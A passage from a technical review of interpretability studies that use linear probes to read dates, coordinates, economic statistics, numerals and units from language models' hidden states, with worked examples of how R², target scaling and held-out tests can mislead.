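| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

When Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers among the entities, or replaced the hidden states with random vectors, the regression could no longer predict the answers. The method therefore does not produce such scores on just any data.

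Elevation scored poorly in all four models. Inaccurate answers cannot fully explain this, because the target was each model's own answer, right or wrong. The models may compute an elevation only in later layers or at later words of the question, or the name's hidden state may encode it in a form that a linear method misses. The population sample mixes towns of a few thousand people with whole states and nations, so the score of 0.79 on raw values could come largely from separating countries and big regions from towns. It does not show how well the hidden states separate a town of 9,000 people from one of 90,000.

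### Several dimensions for one quantity

The best prediction of birth year uses seven components, which PLS combines into one weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. The prediction therefore varies along a single direction, and the components are not seven separate year scales. PLS starts from the direction that covaries most with the answers, and the number of components reflects how many steps it needs to find the final direction.

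A simple case shows why one PLS component may not be enough. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is the year plus how famous the person is, and the second is fame alone. Year and fame are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The first PLS component is then the first coordinate, because fame is uncorrelated with the year, and it gives an $R^2$ of 0.5. The second component lets the regression subtract fame, which raises $R^2$ to 1. A single direction, the first coordinate minus the second, encodes the year exactly, but a different direction covaries most with the year.

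Extra components could also mean that the years lie along a curve, or that the model encodes the birth years of politicians and musicians along somewhat different directions. The component counts cannot distinguish these cases. They do rule out the simplest case, in which birth year has its own axis and everything else about a person is orthogonal to it. One component would then give nearly the best $R^2$ for birth year, but for Llama 2 13B it gave at least half and less than 70% of the best.

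Heinzerling and Inui caution against calling these subspaces small. Each hidden state in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 numbers, but estimates for other models suggest that hidden states actually vary in only about 10 to 70 dimensions. If Llama 2 7B were at the low end of that range, it would be unsurprising for a ten-dimensional subspace to hold all the information about latitude.

A probe can also find directions that have little to do with the quantity, which is one reason to use ridge regression or PLS rather than an ordinary least-squares fit. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work out the weight that ridge regression gives to each principal component:

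$$w_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_i) + \lambda/n}$$

Here $z_i$ is the position of the hidden states along component $i$, and $n$ is the number of examples. Without the penalty $\lambda$, a tiny chance correlation can give an enormous weight to a component along which the hidden states hardly vary. They fitted probes to the true birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, using Llama-2-7B. With the years scaled to a variance of 1, the mean squared error on these same people was 0.07 for the unpenalized probe and 0.25 for the penalized one. Much of the unpenalized probe's lower error must come from overfitting, since fitting 4,096 weights to 8,000 random targets would explain about half their variance. Moving the hidden state along the unpenalized probe's direction also had almost no effect on the year the model predicted.

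### Economic statistics, ages and house prices

Years and coordinates of well-known entities appear often in a model's training text, but Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, tested statistics that few texts mention, such as the share of mortgages in a US county that are at least 90 days overdue. Their data covered 3,142 US counties, 1,986 US listed firms, and regions of Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. For most tests they used Llama 3 8B and fitted ridge probes at layer 25 of 32. They measured how well the probes' estimates and the model's written answers each matched the true figures, using Spearman correlation. They tested the regional probes on states, regions or countries that were absent from the probes' training data.

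| Quantity | Entities | Probe's target | Hidden states | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | US counties | logarithm | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment rate | US counties | raw value | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Overdue mortgages | US counties | raw value | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people | US counties | logarithm | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Average age | German districts | raw value | 0.82 | 0.61 |
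| Total assets | US firms | logarithm | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Return on assets | US firms | cube root | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Price-to-book ratio | US firms | cube root | 0.28 | 0.39 |

On familiar statistics, the model's written answers were about as accurate as the probe. For many large counties the model gave the exact population, which the probe never did. For house prices in UK districts, the probe scored 0.96 and the written answers 0.94. On rarer statistics, the written answers clustered on a few values and the probe did much better, often when trained on only 50 labelled examples.

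For most of these results, Buckmann and colleagues probed the last token of an unfinished sentence such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was", where the model is about to produce a number. A probe on the name alone scored lower for every set of regions, but about equally well on most variables for firms. Naming the quantity had hardly mattered for Gurnee and Tegmark's dates and coordinates. Perhaps models recall a famous person's era whenever the name appears, but work out a county's unemployment rate only when the text requires it.

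The paper's subtitle claims that language models "know more than they say", but the probe may be inferring some of what it predicts. If the hidden state records that a county is rural, poor and in debt, a regression can learn from the labels how these traits relate to overdue mortgages, even if the model stores no figure for overdue mortgages. This resembles the probe that learns latitudes from country features, although this probe also has to work for counties in states it wasn't trained on. Buckmann and colleagues themselves write of a "generalised economic understanding" rather than stored figures. Either way, the hidden states contain useful information that the written answers don't reveal.

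The result held for models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes worked better on larger models, and at both 8 and 70 billion parameters they scored 0.16 higher than the written answers on average. Longer reasoning did not close the gap. QwQ-32B, which reasons step by step before it answers, used a median of 1,767 tokens per question, compared with 8 for its base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, but was not consistently more accurate. A probe on the base model's hidden states was more accurate than both models' answers on most variables.

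The first few principal components also capture the sizes of counties and firms. With only five components, the probe reached 0.81 for county population and 0.88 for total assets. For the ratio of a firm's costs to its revenue, its score fell from 0.61 with the full hidden state to 0.07 with five components. Size in the everyday sense thus seems to be one of the main ways these hidden states differ, at least in terms of rank order.

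These results do not show whether the scale is logarithmic. Buckmann and colleagues took logarithms of skewed variables, or cube roots where values could be negative, to keep a few giant counties and firms from dominating the fit. They did not compare these targets with raw values, and their main score does not depend on the spacing between values.

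## Reading the size of numbers written in the text

Unlike a probe on names, a probe on numerals does not depend on the model's factual recall, so a wrong prediction must come from how the model encodes the numeral or from the probe itself. Linear probes on numerals reach very high $R^2$ scores but rarely recover the exact number.

### Numbers in addition problems

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters on addition problems in *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially*, the first version of their study. The final version added Mistral 7B. They generated 9,000 problems such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits and both numbers in a problem the same length. At each layer, they trained a ridge probe on 80% of the problems to predict $\log_2$ of a number and tested it on another 10%.

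The correlation and $R^2$ were high at every layer, peaked in the intermediate layers and then slowly fell. At layer 2, numbers with the same number of digits got much the same prediction. At layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely, and at layer 30 they were more scattered. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number from its length and then refines the estimate. The late loss of precision makes sense because the last layers have to predict the next token, which in these problems doesn't depend on the number's exact value.

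*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reports a similar decline across layers for the final number in a sequence. But its probes fitted about 4,100 weights to 4,500 examples with no penalty on large weights, so part of the decline may come from overfitting.

The bands at layer 2 help explain why $R^2$ was high from the start. For this mix of number lengths, the number of digits alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in $\log_2$ of the numbers. A probe that only counted digits would predict about 475 for every three-digit number and would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.8, but its $R^2$ would still be 0.99.

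A control experiment shows that the probes detected more than the number of digits. Zhu and colleagues trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the two numbers in the problem. A probe that detected only digit count would predict the random number as well as the real ones, but the probes had lower errors on the numbers in the text. Probes for the second number did no better than the control at positions before that number appeared.

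Zhu and colleagues also probed eight-digit numbers one token at a time, which is possible because Llama 2 and Mistral give each digit its own token. In "12345678", they tried to read 12 at the token "2", 123 at the token "3", and so on, and the probes worked at every position. The partial numbers at any one position all have the same number of digits, so digit counting can't explain this result. As the partial number grew longer, $R^2$ stayed about the same, but the share of predictions within 1% of the true value fell. It fell less in Mistral than in Llama 2.

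The larger Llama 2 model encoded the numbers no more accurately than the smaller one, and Mistral did better than both. A probe with a hidden layer of 256 units did not improve on the linear probe. The linear probe's weights were spread over the whole hidden state, so the models do not encode numbers in a few dedicated dimensions.

### Approximate size and exact value

In the first version of the study, the probes recovered the exact integer less than 5% of the time at every layer. The final version only required predictions to be within 1% of the true value, but fewer than half met this looser test at any layer. Zhu and colleagues describe exact reconstruction with linear probes as extremely difficult. They suggest that the models may use a nearly linear code, perhaps something like a computer's floating-point format, which stores a number's leading digits and exponent separately.

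Recovering the exact integer is hard for a probe that predicts logarithms, because its estimate must fall within half a unit of the true value. That allows an error of 1% for the number 50, but only one part in ten billion for 5,000,000,000. Any noisy estimate of size would therefore miss the exact value of most of the test numbers. But the probes also did poorly on small numbers, even in problems that the models answered correctly, so the models must have had more precise information than the probes extracted.

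Levy and Geva (2024) also point out in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that an error of 1% turns 120 into 121. They recovered whole numbers up to 2,000 far more often when they read each digit separately. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe built from sine waves to recover nearly all integers from 0 to 999 in most of their models. They argue that earlier results were imprecise because of the probes used. These findings do not rule out a rough code for size, since a hidden state can contain both that and an accurate code for digits.

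Zhu and colleagues tested 10,000 additions of eight-digit numbers, which the Llama 2 models often got wrong. Although the probes read each number only roughly, adding the two readings gave an estimate near the correct sum, while many of the models' written answers were far off. The researchers also probed for the models' own answers, right or wrong. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's predictions for large sums looked almost random, but in the 13-billion-parameter model they still roughly followed the answers. The larger model's advantage thus appeared in the calculation, not in the encoding of the inputs.

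### Raw values and logarithms as targets

A probe trained on logarithms and one trained on raw values can score equally well but make very different errors, because ridge regression minimizes squared errors in whichever target is used. An error of 0.1 in $\log_2$ is an error of about 7% for any number, which is 3.6 for the number 50 and 359 million for 5 billion. These two errors count equally when the probe is trained on logarithms. When it is trained on raw values, the larger error counts $10^{16}$ times as much, so errors on small numbers have almost no effect on the fit.

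$R^2$ shares this bias. The following values come from a calculation for two artificial probes on Zhu and colleagues' mix of lengths.

| Artificial probe | R², raw values | R², logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts ten-digit numbers perfectly and 1 for all others | 0.99 | −3.2 |
| Knows only the number of digits | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The probe in the top row is useless for eight-ninths of the numbers, but their sizes and errors are tiny next to the spread of the ten-digit numbers, so its $R^2$ on raw values is close to perfect. Computing $R^2$ on logarithms exposes this failure. But when a dataset covers many powers of ten, differences in length account for so much of the variance that errors among numbers of the same length barely lower the score. The median relative error, or the share of predictions within 1% of the true value, measures precision better.

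Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues found a similar contrast in embeddings from major providers (*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, 2026). Linear models reconstructed numbers with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, but principal components explained less than 40% of the variance in the embeddings. Reconstruction got worse for numbers with more decimal places and for mixtures of positive and negative numbers.

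Zhu and colleagues used only logarithms as targets, so their results support neither a linear scale nor a logarithmic one. Cacioli, however, cites them as having found that linear targets predict better than logarithmic ones, in contrast to studies that found logarithmic spacing.

Kadlčík and colleagues fit both raw values and logarithms to the embeddings that enter a model's first layer. But they counted a prediction as correct only if it rounded to the exact integer. By that measure, 499 is as wrong as 3 when the answer is 500, so the comparison is little help in judging which target better captures approximate size.

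A probe can also predict the power of ten separately from the rest of the number. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, did this to predict the next number that Llama 2 7B would write in a time series. One small neural network chose the power of ten, and was right more than 90% of the time, while another predicted the number divided by that power. They report that ordinary squared-error training favoured the largest values and that taking logarithms did not fix this. Their series contained negative numbers and values near zero, for which a logarithm is undefined or extreme. The probes were nonlinear and combined eight layers, so the result is evidence about what the hidden states contain, but not about whether a single direction encodes it.

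### Mixed notation and scientific papers

Yuchi and colleagues applied linear probes to seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their synthetic dataset has 11,200 questions, split equally among number lengths from 2 to 9 digits. Each question compares a number in scientific notation with one in ordinary notation, as in "Which is larger, $5.7 \times 10^2$ or 580?" They trained ridge probes on the hidden state at each numeral's last token to predict $\log_2$ of its value, and chose the best layer using separate validation data.

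For Mistral 7B, a probe trained on both notations together reached an $R^2$ above 0.998. Digit count alone would give an $R^2$ of about 0.988 on this dataset, so the probe also captured most of the differences between numbers of the same length. The median relative error was 2.3%. If the error were the same for numbers of every size, half of the predictions for numbers near 1,000 would fall between about 978 and 1,023. For scientific notation, the probe worked best on layers near the top of the model, perhaps because the model has to combine the leading digits with an exponent that comes later.

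For a more realistic test, Yuchi and colleagues ran full scientific papers from arXiv through the models and probed 5,000 numerals. The best probe for Mistral had an $R^2$ of 0.51 and a median relative error of 19.06%, so half of its predictions were off by more than a factor of 1.19.

The median error of 19% and the $R^2$ of 0.51 together suggest that the probe was fairly accurate for many numerals and wrong by large factors for others. If the errors were normally distributed, these figures would imply that about two-thirds of the numerals lay within a factor of 1.45 of a typical value, which is hardly possible in a sample that mixes ordinary decimals with scientific notation.

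Yuchi and colleagues suspect that numbers with different roles in a paper occupy different subspaces, which a single linear probe cannot cover. Their search pattern may have made this worse. It accepts any digits on either side of a decimal point, so it would also match section numbers such as 3.1, whose size a model is unlikely to encode. The probe also had only 4,000 training numerals for 4,096 weights, so a larger sample might raise the score with the same method.

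The synthetic result, by contrast, probably makes the probes look too accurate. Yuchi and colleagues write that an error as low as 2.3% is possible only because the probes are overfitted to very specific prompts, and probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in Llama 3.2 1B, where probes for exact values failed on natural text if they were trained on artificial arithmetic prompts, but worked on both if they were trained on natural text. The 2.3% error therefore shows how well a probe can do on one template, and accuracy in ordinary text is probably much closer to the arXiv result.

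### Ranking two numbers from separate readings

The probes' errors limit how well their predictions can rank two numbers. A relative error $r$ corresponds to an error of $\log_2(1 + r)$ in the probe's units:

$$\log_2(1.023) \approx 0.033 \qquad\qquad \log_2(1.1906) \approx 0.25$$

The numbers 570 and 580 differ by only 0.025 in $\log_2$, which is less than the median error on the synthetic prompts. If the probe overestimates 570 by 2.3%, it predicts 583 and puts the pair in the wrong order even if its prediction for 580 is exact. The prediction for 580 also has an error, which usually makes the comparison less accurate.

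Suppose the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and the probability of ranking $a$ and $b$ correctly is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\log_2(a/b)|}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the median error divided by 0.674. The formula gives the following results for the two median errors.

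| Numbers | Difference in log₂ | Correct with 2.3% error | Correct with 19.06% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 570 and 580 | 0.025 | 64% | 52% |
| 1,000 and 1,100 | 0.14 | 98% | 60% |
| 1,000 and 1,149 | 0.20 | over 99% | 65% |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

Yuchi and colleagues ranked each pair of numbers in their synthetic dataset by comparing the two predicted sizes. In all seven models, accuracy began to fall once the numbers were within a factor of 2 of each other, and it was no better than chance when they differed by less than 0.2 in $\log_2$, or about 15%. This accuracy is far worse than in the column for a 2.3% error and closer to that in the column for a 19% error, although the numbers come from the synthetic prompts.

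Part of the explanation may be that the 2.3% median error comes from Mistral's best layer, and other models may have larger errors. The median also doesn't show how large the errors above it are. On this dataset, an $R^2$ of 0.998 is compatible with a root-mean-square error as high as 0.34, ten times the median error. Normally distributed errors of that size would give 98% correct rankings at a factor of 2 and 66% at a difference of 0.2, which roughly fits the observed decline. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.998 can therefore still fail to distinguish 1,000 from 1,100 reliably.

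Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe on the last token of the question to predict $\log_2(a/b)$ directly. It ranked pairs more accurately than the two separate readings in every model and at every ratio. A linear classifier trained only to pick the larger number was even more accurate in four of the seven models, although most of the seven did little better than chance when they had to write the answer. By the end of the question, the model has processed both numerals together and may have compared their digits, so its comparison may avoid the errors of two separate size estimates.

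## Whether a probe still works on new kinds of entities, notations and units

Most probes are tested on examples much like their training examples, such as a French town when the training set includes thousands of other places in France. A probe can do well on such a test without finding a scale that covers all places. A harder test is to leave a whole country, type of entity or notation out of training and check whether the probe still works on it.

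### Country features and a latitude scale

Gurnee and Tegmark's imagined model that stores only countries shows why this matters. Take Sweden at about 62° north, Italy at 43° and Kenya at 0°. Suppose the model has one feature per country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe trained on all three countries can then predict

$$\hat{y} = 62\,x_{\text{Sweden}} + 43\,x_{\text{Italy}} + 0\,x_{\text{Kenya}}$$

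and every place gets its country's latitude. Without Italian places in the training data, the probe cannot learn a weight for Italy's feature and gives Italy the average of the other two, 31°. The table repeats the calculation for each country, with equal numbers of places and almost no penalty on the weights.

| Country left out | True latitude | Country features only | Country features and "in Europe" | One latitude coordinate |
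|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 62 | 21.5 | 28.7 | 62 |
| Italy | 43 | 31 | 41.3 | 43 |
| Kenya | 0 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 0 |

If a model has only country features, the probe predicts the latitudes of held-out countries in reverse order, because leaving out a northern country lowers the average of the rest. A model with a real latitude coordinate passes the test. But adding one feature shared by Sweden and Italy to the country features also brings the prediction for Italy to 41°, which is almost right, even though the model still has no latitude scale. A probe can therefore succeed on a held-out country by using features for larger regions.

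### Leaving out countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark trained a series of probes, each with one block of data left out: a country, a US state, a New York borough, a century of deaths, a decade of releases or a year of headlines. They scored the probes by proximity error. For each entity, this is the share of entities whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. A perfect prediction scores 0, and random predictions average 0.5. They prefer this measure for places because a 500 km error matters more on the crowded US East Coast than in Siberia.

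The table shows the average proximity errors for Llama 2 70B and those from a second experiment that left out types of entity, such as books or lakes.

| Dataset | Block in training | Block left out | Type in training | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
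| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Leaving a century out of the probe's training data barely changed the error, while leaving out a country more than doubled it. For a missing New York borough, the predictions were not much better than random. Using a larger model barely helped with missing countries, with an error of 0.170 at 7 billion parameters, 0.156 at 13 billion and 0.164 at 70 billion.

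Plots of the predictions show that the probes place held-out countries and states correctly relative to other places, judging by the angle between the true and predicted centres, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark see this as weak evidence that the model itself has learned spatial features and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. They also found, consistent with this, that the Spearman correlation rose faster than $R^2$ as they gave the probes more principal components.

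They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features, like "in Europe" in the example, could produce the same result. They guess that the model represents each place as a mixture of the nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several scales. If so, a country left out of the probe's training data would share its coarse reference points with its neighbours, but its fine ones would be absent from that data. The probe should then find the right region but miss the exact coordinates.

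Barenholtz left out larger blocks: whole continents, and five periods with about the same number of deaths in each. He then computed a single $R^2$ over the predictions for all the missing blocks. Zero is not the score of an uninformed probe here. If a probe knows nothing about a missing block and predicts the mean of the others, then with $K$ blocks of equal size

$$R^2 = -\eta^2\left(\frac{K^2}{(K-1)^2} - 1\right)$$

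where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance that lies between blocks. For the five periods this comes to roughly −0.5.

| Vectors | Year of death, random split | Period left out | Latitude, continent left out | Longitude, continent left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.89 |
| word2vec | 0.43 | −0.16 | −0.40 | −0.94 |
| Wikipedia2Vec articles | 0.80 | −0.27 | −0.03 | −0.68 |
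| Pythia-2.8B | 0.68 | 0.11 | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.19 | −0.22 | −0.64 |

Barenholtz concludes that none of the representations generalizes well, which is fair for exact dates and coordinates. For dates, however, the fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles matched Llama-2-7B on a random split but scored −0.27 when periods were left out, while Llama-2-7B scored 0.19. The comparison is inexact because only some of the people have an article vector, but it suggests that Llama-2-7B's code for time depends less on each era's vocabulary.

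The language model's errors were mostly at the ends of the timeline. The median error was 97 years for people who died between 1600 and 1814, whereas guessing the mean death year of the other periods would typically be off by at least 250. The median error was 337 years for deaths after 1814 and 509 for deaths before 1151. A linear probe has to extrapolate to these two periods, but it can interpolate for those in the middle. Nearly every century that Gurnee and Tegmark left out also lay between centuries in the training data, which helps explain why their errors barely rose.

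A probe also often has to extrapolate when a continent is left out of its training data. Without the Americas, the data contain few places far west of Greenwich, and the probe on Llama-2-7B missed American longitudes by a median of 152 degrees, slightly worse than the probe on word embeddings. When Asia was left out, the Llama-2-7B probe missed latitude by only 6.5 degrees, since Asia's latitudes overlap with those of other continents. These errors measure only absolute position, so they neither support nor contradict the claim that relative position transfers.

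### Separate directions for separate types

A probe trained on a mixture of cities and lakes could also combine a separate latitude direction for each. Suppose a city at latitude $\phi$ has the hidden state $\phi u$ and a lake has $\phi v$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one and are at right angles. Then

$$(u + v)\cdot \phi u = \phi \qquad\qquad (u + v)\cdot \phi v = \phi \qquad\qquad u \cdot \phi v = 0$$

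Suppose a model encodes latitude along a direction $u$ for cities and an orthogonal direction $v$ for lakes. The probe $u + v$ predicts latitude perfectly for both types, but a probe trained only on cities learns $u$ and predicts the same latitude for every lake. Only testing a probe on a type left out of its training can distinguish this case from one in which both types share a direction.

In Gurnee and Tegmark's test, most probes still worked on an entity type left out of training. The error did not rise for historical figures, and it rose only from 0.113 to 0.147 for world places. Gurnee and Tegmark did not leave out types that make up most of a dataset, such as songs or populated places, which partly explains why the two "in training" columns differ.

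The exception was entertainment, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. But the Spearman correlation stayed high, so the probe still put the works roughly in order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the predictions were shifted, because songs, films and books are not spread evenly over the decades. For example, if most of the books were older than the songs and films, a probe trained without books might date them all too late and still rank them correctly.

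They also found individual feed-forward neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction and which responded to the date or location of every type of entity in the datasets. The model learned these weights by predicting text, so training on date and coordinate labels cannot have combined separate directions for different types of entity in them. However, Gurnee and Tegmark chose the neurons for their similarity to a probe trained on all types, so they may not be typical of how the model stores dates and places.

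### Ordinary and scientific notation

Yuchi and colleagues also trained separate $\log_2$ probes on ordinary numerals and on scientific notation. The probe for ordinary numerals reached an $R^2$ of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and the probe for scientific notation reached 0.34 on ordinary numerals. On this dataset, those scores mean the probes were typically off by factors of about 34 and 75, respectively. Their probe trained on both notations scored above 0.998.

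The probe trained on both notations shows that at least one direction gives the right size for either notation. A later layer could in principle use that direction to read a number's size in either notation. But the equations for cities and lakes show that such a direction can exist even when the two codes have nothing in common. The partial transfer is better evidence that the codes overlap, because if they were at right angles, a probe trained on one notation would score zero or less on the other.

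Yuchi and colleagues say that a probe trained on one notation transfers poorly to the other because many directions fit its training data about equally well, and nothing in training favours those that work on both notations. Poor transfer therefore doesn't show that the model has two separate scales.

Reading each number at its last token may also have hurt transfer. In scientific notation, that token is probably the exponent, which alone gives the power of ten, while the last token of 580 is a 0 or a group of digits. A probe trained on scientific notation can therefore do well mainly by recognizing the exponent. Yuchi and colleagues also chose the best layer for each probe on its own notation, and that layer may not suit the other notation.

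A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.56 could also rank every number correctly. If it overestimated every number in scientific notation by the same factor of 34, $R^2$ would be 0.56 and the Spearman correlation would be 1. Yuchi and colleagues give no rank correlations for these tests, so it is unclear whether order transfers between notations as it seems to between countries.

### Digits, words and tasks

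Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied the numbers 1 to 9 as digits and as English words in sentences for different tasks, such as counting apples, adding, or naming the next number. They used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. In all four models, the nine numbers were arranged similarly from task to task. After they rotated, shifted and rescaled one task's arrangement to fit another's, the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers.

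The tasks' arrangements of numbers lay in mostly different parts of the activation space. In the mathematical Qwen model, the main directions of variation for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another, though the closest pair, "the number after" and "the number before", reached 36 to 42%. But the best-matching linear combinations between two tasks typically had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. Hu and colleagues conclude that the tasks share the relations between numbers, not fixed positions.

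This would mean that a probe needs refitting for each task, but the study doesn't test that directly. Size may account for only a small part of the variation at each number, so two tasks could share a size direction and still overlap by less than 20%. The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because each task has only nine numbers and five sentences, and with so few examples a search for the best-matching combinations finds high correlations partly by chance. Hu and colleagues report a shuffled baseline for the rotated arrangements but not for these correlations.

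Digits and words formed two separate groups with nearly parallel layouts. If the layouts are also parallel along the size direction, a probe trained on "3" and "7" should put "three" and "seven" in the right order, perhaps with a constant error. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports closer agreement in two neurons from Llama-3.1-8B. One responded most strongly to numbers near 18, and the other's response changed in only one direction as the numbers grew. Both responded almost identically to "17" and "seventeen", with a correlation of 0.96 between the curves for digits and words. These two neurons were hand-picked, however. Cacioli planned to compare "47" with "forty-seven" for a larger set of numbers but did not run the test.

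### Units of measurement

A model must use both the number and the unit to place "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" at the same point. Cacioli tested whether Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B do this for durations and distances. Hidden states for different magnitudes in the same unit were more similar than those for equal magnitudes in different units. He concludes that the models' arrangement of magnitudes depends on the wording and does not carry over between units, but gives no similarity values.

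His conclusion is too strong for a single direction, because he compared whole hidden states. Suppose "seconds" and "minutes" each have a coordinate of strength 3, and a third coordinate holds the base-10 logarithm of the duration in seconds:

| Expression | Seconds | Minutes | Duration | Cosine similarity with "120 seconds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 3 | 0 | 2.08 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 0 | 3 | 2.08 | 0.32 |
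| 1 second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

"120 seconds" is much more similar to "1 second" than to "2 minutes", yet the third coordinate gives the right duration for all three. Cacioli also took the hidden state at the last token of each expression, which is normally part of the unit, so we should expect large differences between units. He had planned to repeat the study with all durations in seconds and all distances in metres if similarity across units was low. It was low in his check, but he did not repeat the study.

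In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model that converts both lengths to a common scale should choose 1.2 m. If a model relies on simpler cues, those cues conflict, because 110 is the larger number but the metre is the larger unit.

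To see which cues mattered, they fitted regressions to the model's preference, measured as the difference in average log-probability between the two answers. The results below are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on metric lengths. Near ties are pairs whose two lengths differ by a factor of no more than about 1.6.

| Predictors of the model's preference | R², all pairs | R², near ties |
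|---|---|---|
| Difference between the converted lengths | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both converted lengths | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Difference in numbers, difference in units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The score of 0.022 is not evidence against a common scale, because the regression learned one slope from all the pairs and so predicts almost no preference near a tie, even for a model that converts perfectly and always picks the longer length. The score of 0.763 is better evidence against one. If a model converted exactly, knowing which number and which unit is larger would barely help predict its choice in a near tie between different units. But some of that score may come from pairs in the same unit, where the larger number is the right answer.

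Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on these cues than on exact conversion. But when they replaced the parts of the hidden state that best matched the two converted quantities, the answers changed as predicted more often than chance. So the models seem to compute a common scale to some extent, though it explains their answers less well than the separate cues do. Neither Sasaki and colleagues nor Cacioli trained a probe on one unit and tested it on another, which would be the direct counterpart of the two-notation test.

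### Training on varied examples

Probes for another quantity, the number of tokens a model has left to write, transfer better when trained on natural text than on synthetic tasks. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tests such probes on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset beat a simple baseline on 29 of 44 tests with other datasets. Probes trained on synthetic tasks beat it on 2 of 28, and in both cases the probe was trained on counting up and tested on counting down. Štefánik and colleagues found the same pattern with their probes for exact numbers.

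Training on varied examples forces a probe to drop features that work for only one template or notation. If the model encodes categories separately, varied training does not merge those codes, so the probe still needs to be tested on a category left out of training. In such tests, date probes work well on held-out centuries and new kinds of historical figures, while place probes recover relative positions but not exact coordinates. Probes transfer only partly between notations unless they were trained on both, and transfer between units has not been shown.

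## Distances between hidden states and the case for a logarithmic scale

A probe's training target imposes a scale on its predictions, so a probe trained on logarithms cannot show that the model's own scale is logarithmic. Some researchers therefore measure the distances between hidden states for different numbers. Across several powers of ten, they find that large numbers are strongly compressed, close to what a logarithm would give. It is less clear how much of this compression reflects a number's size and how much reflects its length in digits.

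### Numbers grouped around powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six models prompts that repeat numbers around an equals sign, such as "7=7, 1012=1012, 104=104, 95=". They took the hidden state at the last equals sign, where the model is about to repeat the number, and kept only numbers that the model copied correctly. The numbers came from 1 to 20 and from ranges of 40 around larger powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They projected the hidden states at each layer onto the first principal component and reported results for the layer where this component explained the most variance.

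Their scaling index, $\beta$, describes how the gaps between groups change. If $p_i$ is the average position of the group around $10^i$, they choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit

$$p_{i+1} - p_i \approx \alpha\beta^i$$

To see what $\beta$ measures, suppose that a number's position is a power of its value, $p(n) = n^\gamma$. The gaps are then

$$10^{\gamma(i+1)} - 10^{\gamma i} = (10^\gamma - 1)(10^\gamma)^i$$

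so $\beta = 10^\gamma$. A linear scale has $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 10$, and a square-root scale has $\beta \approx 3.2$. On a logarithmic scale every tenfold increase covers the same distance, so $\beta = 1$. A value below 1 means that the gaps shrink, which is stronger compression than a logarithm gives.

The table shows the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between value and position, and the index $\beta$. The letter columns are a control using random letter strings matched in length to the tokenized numbers.

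| Model | PCA: ρ | PCA: β | Letters, PCA: ρ | Letters, PCA: β | PLS: ρ | PLS: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
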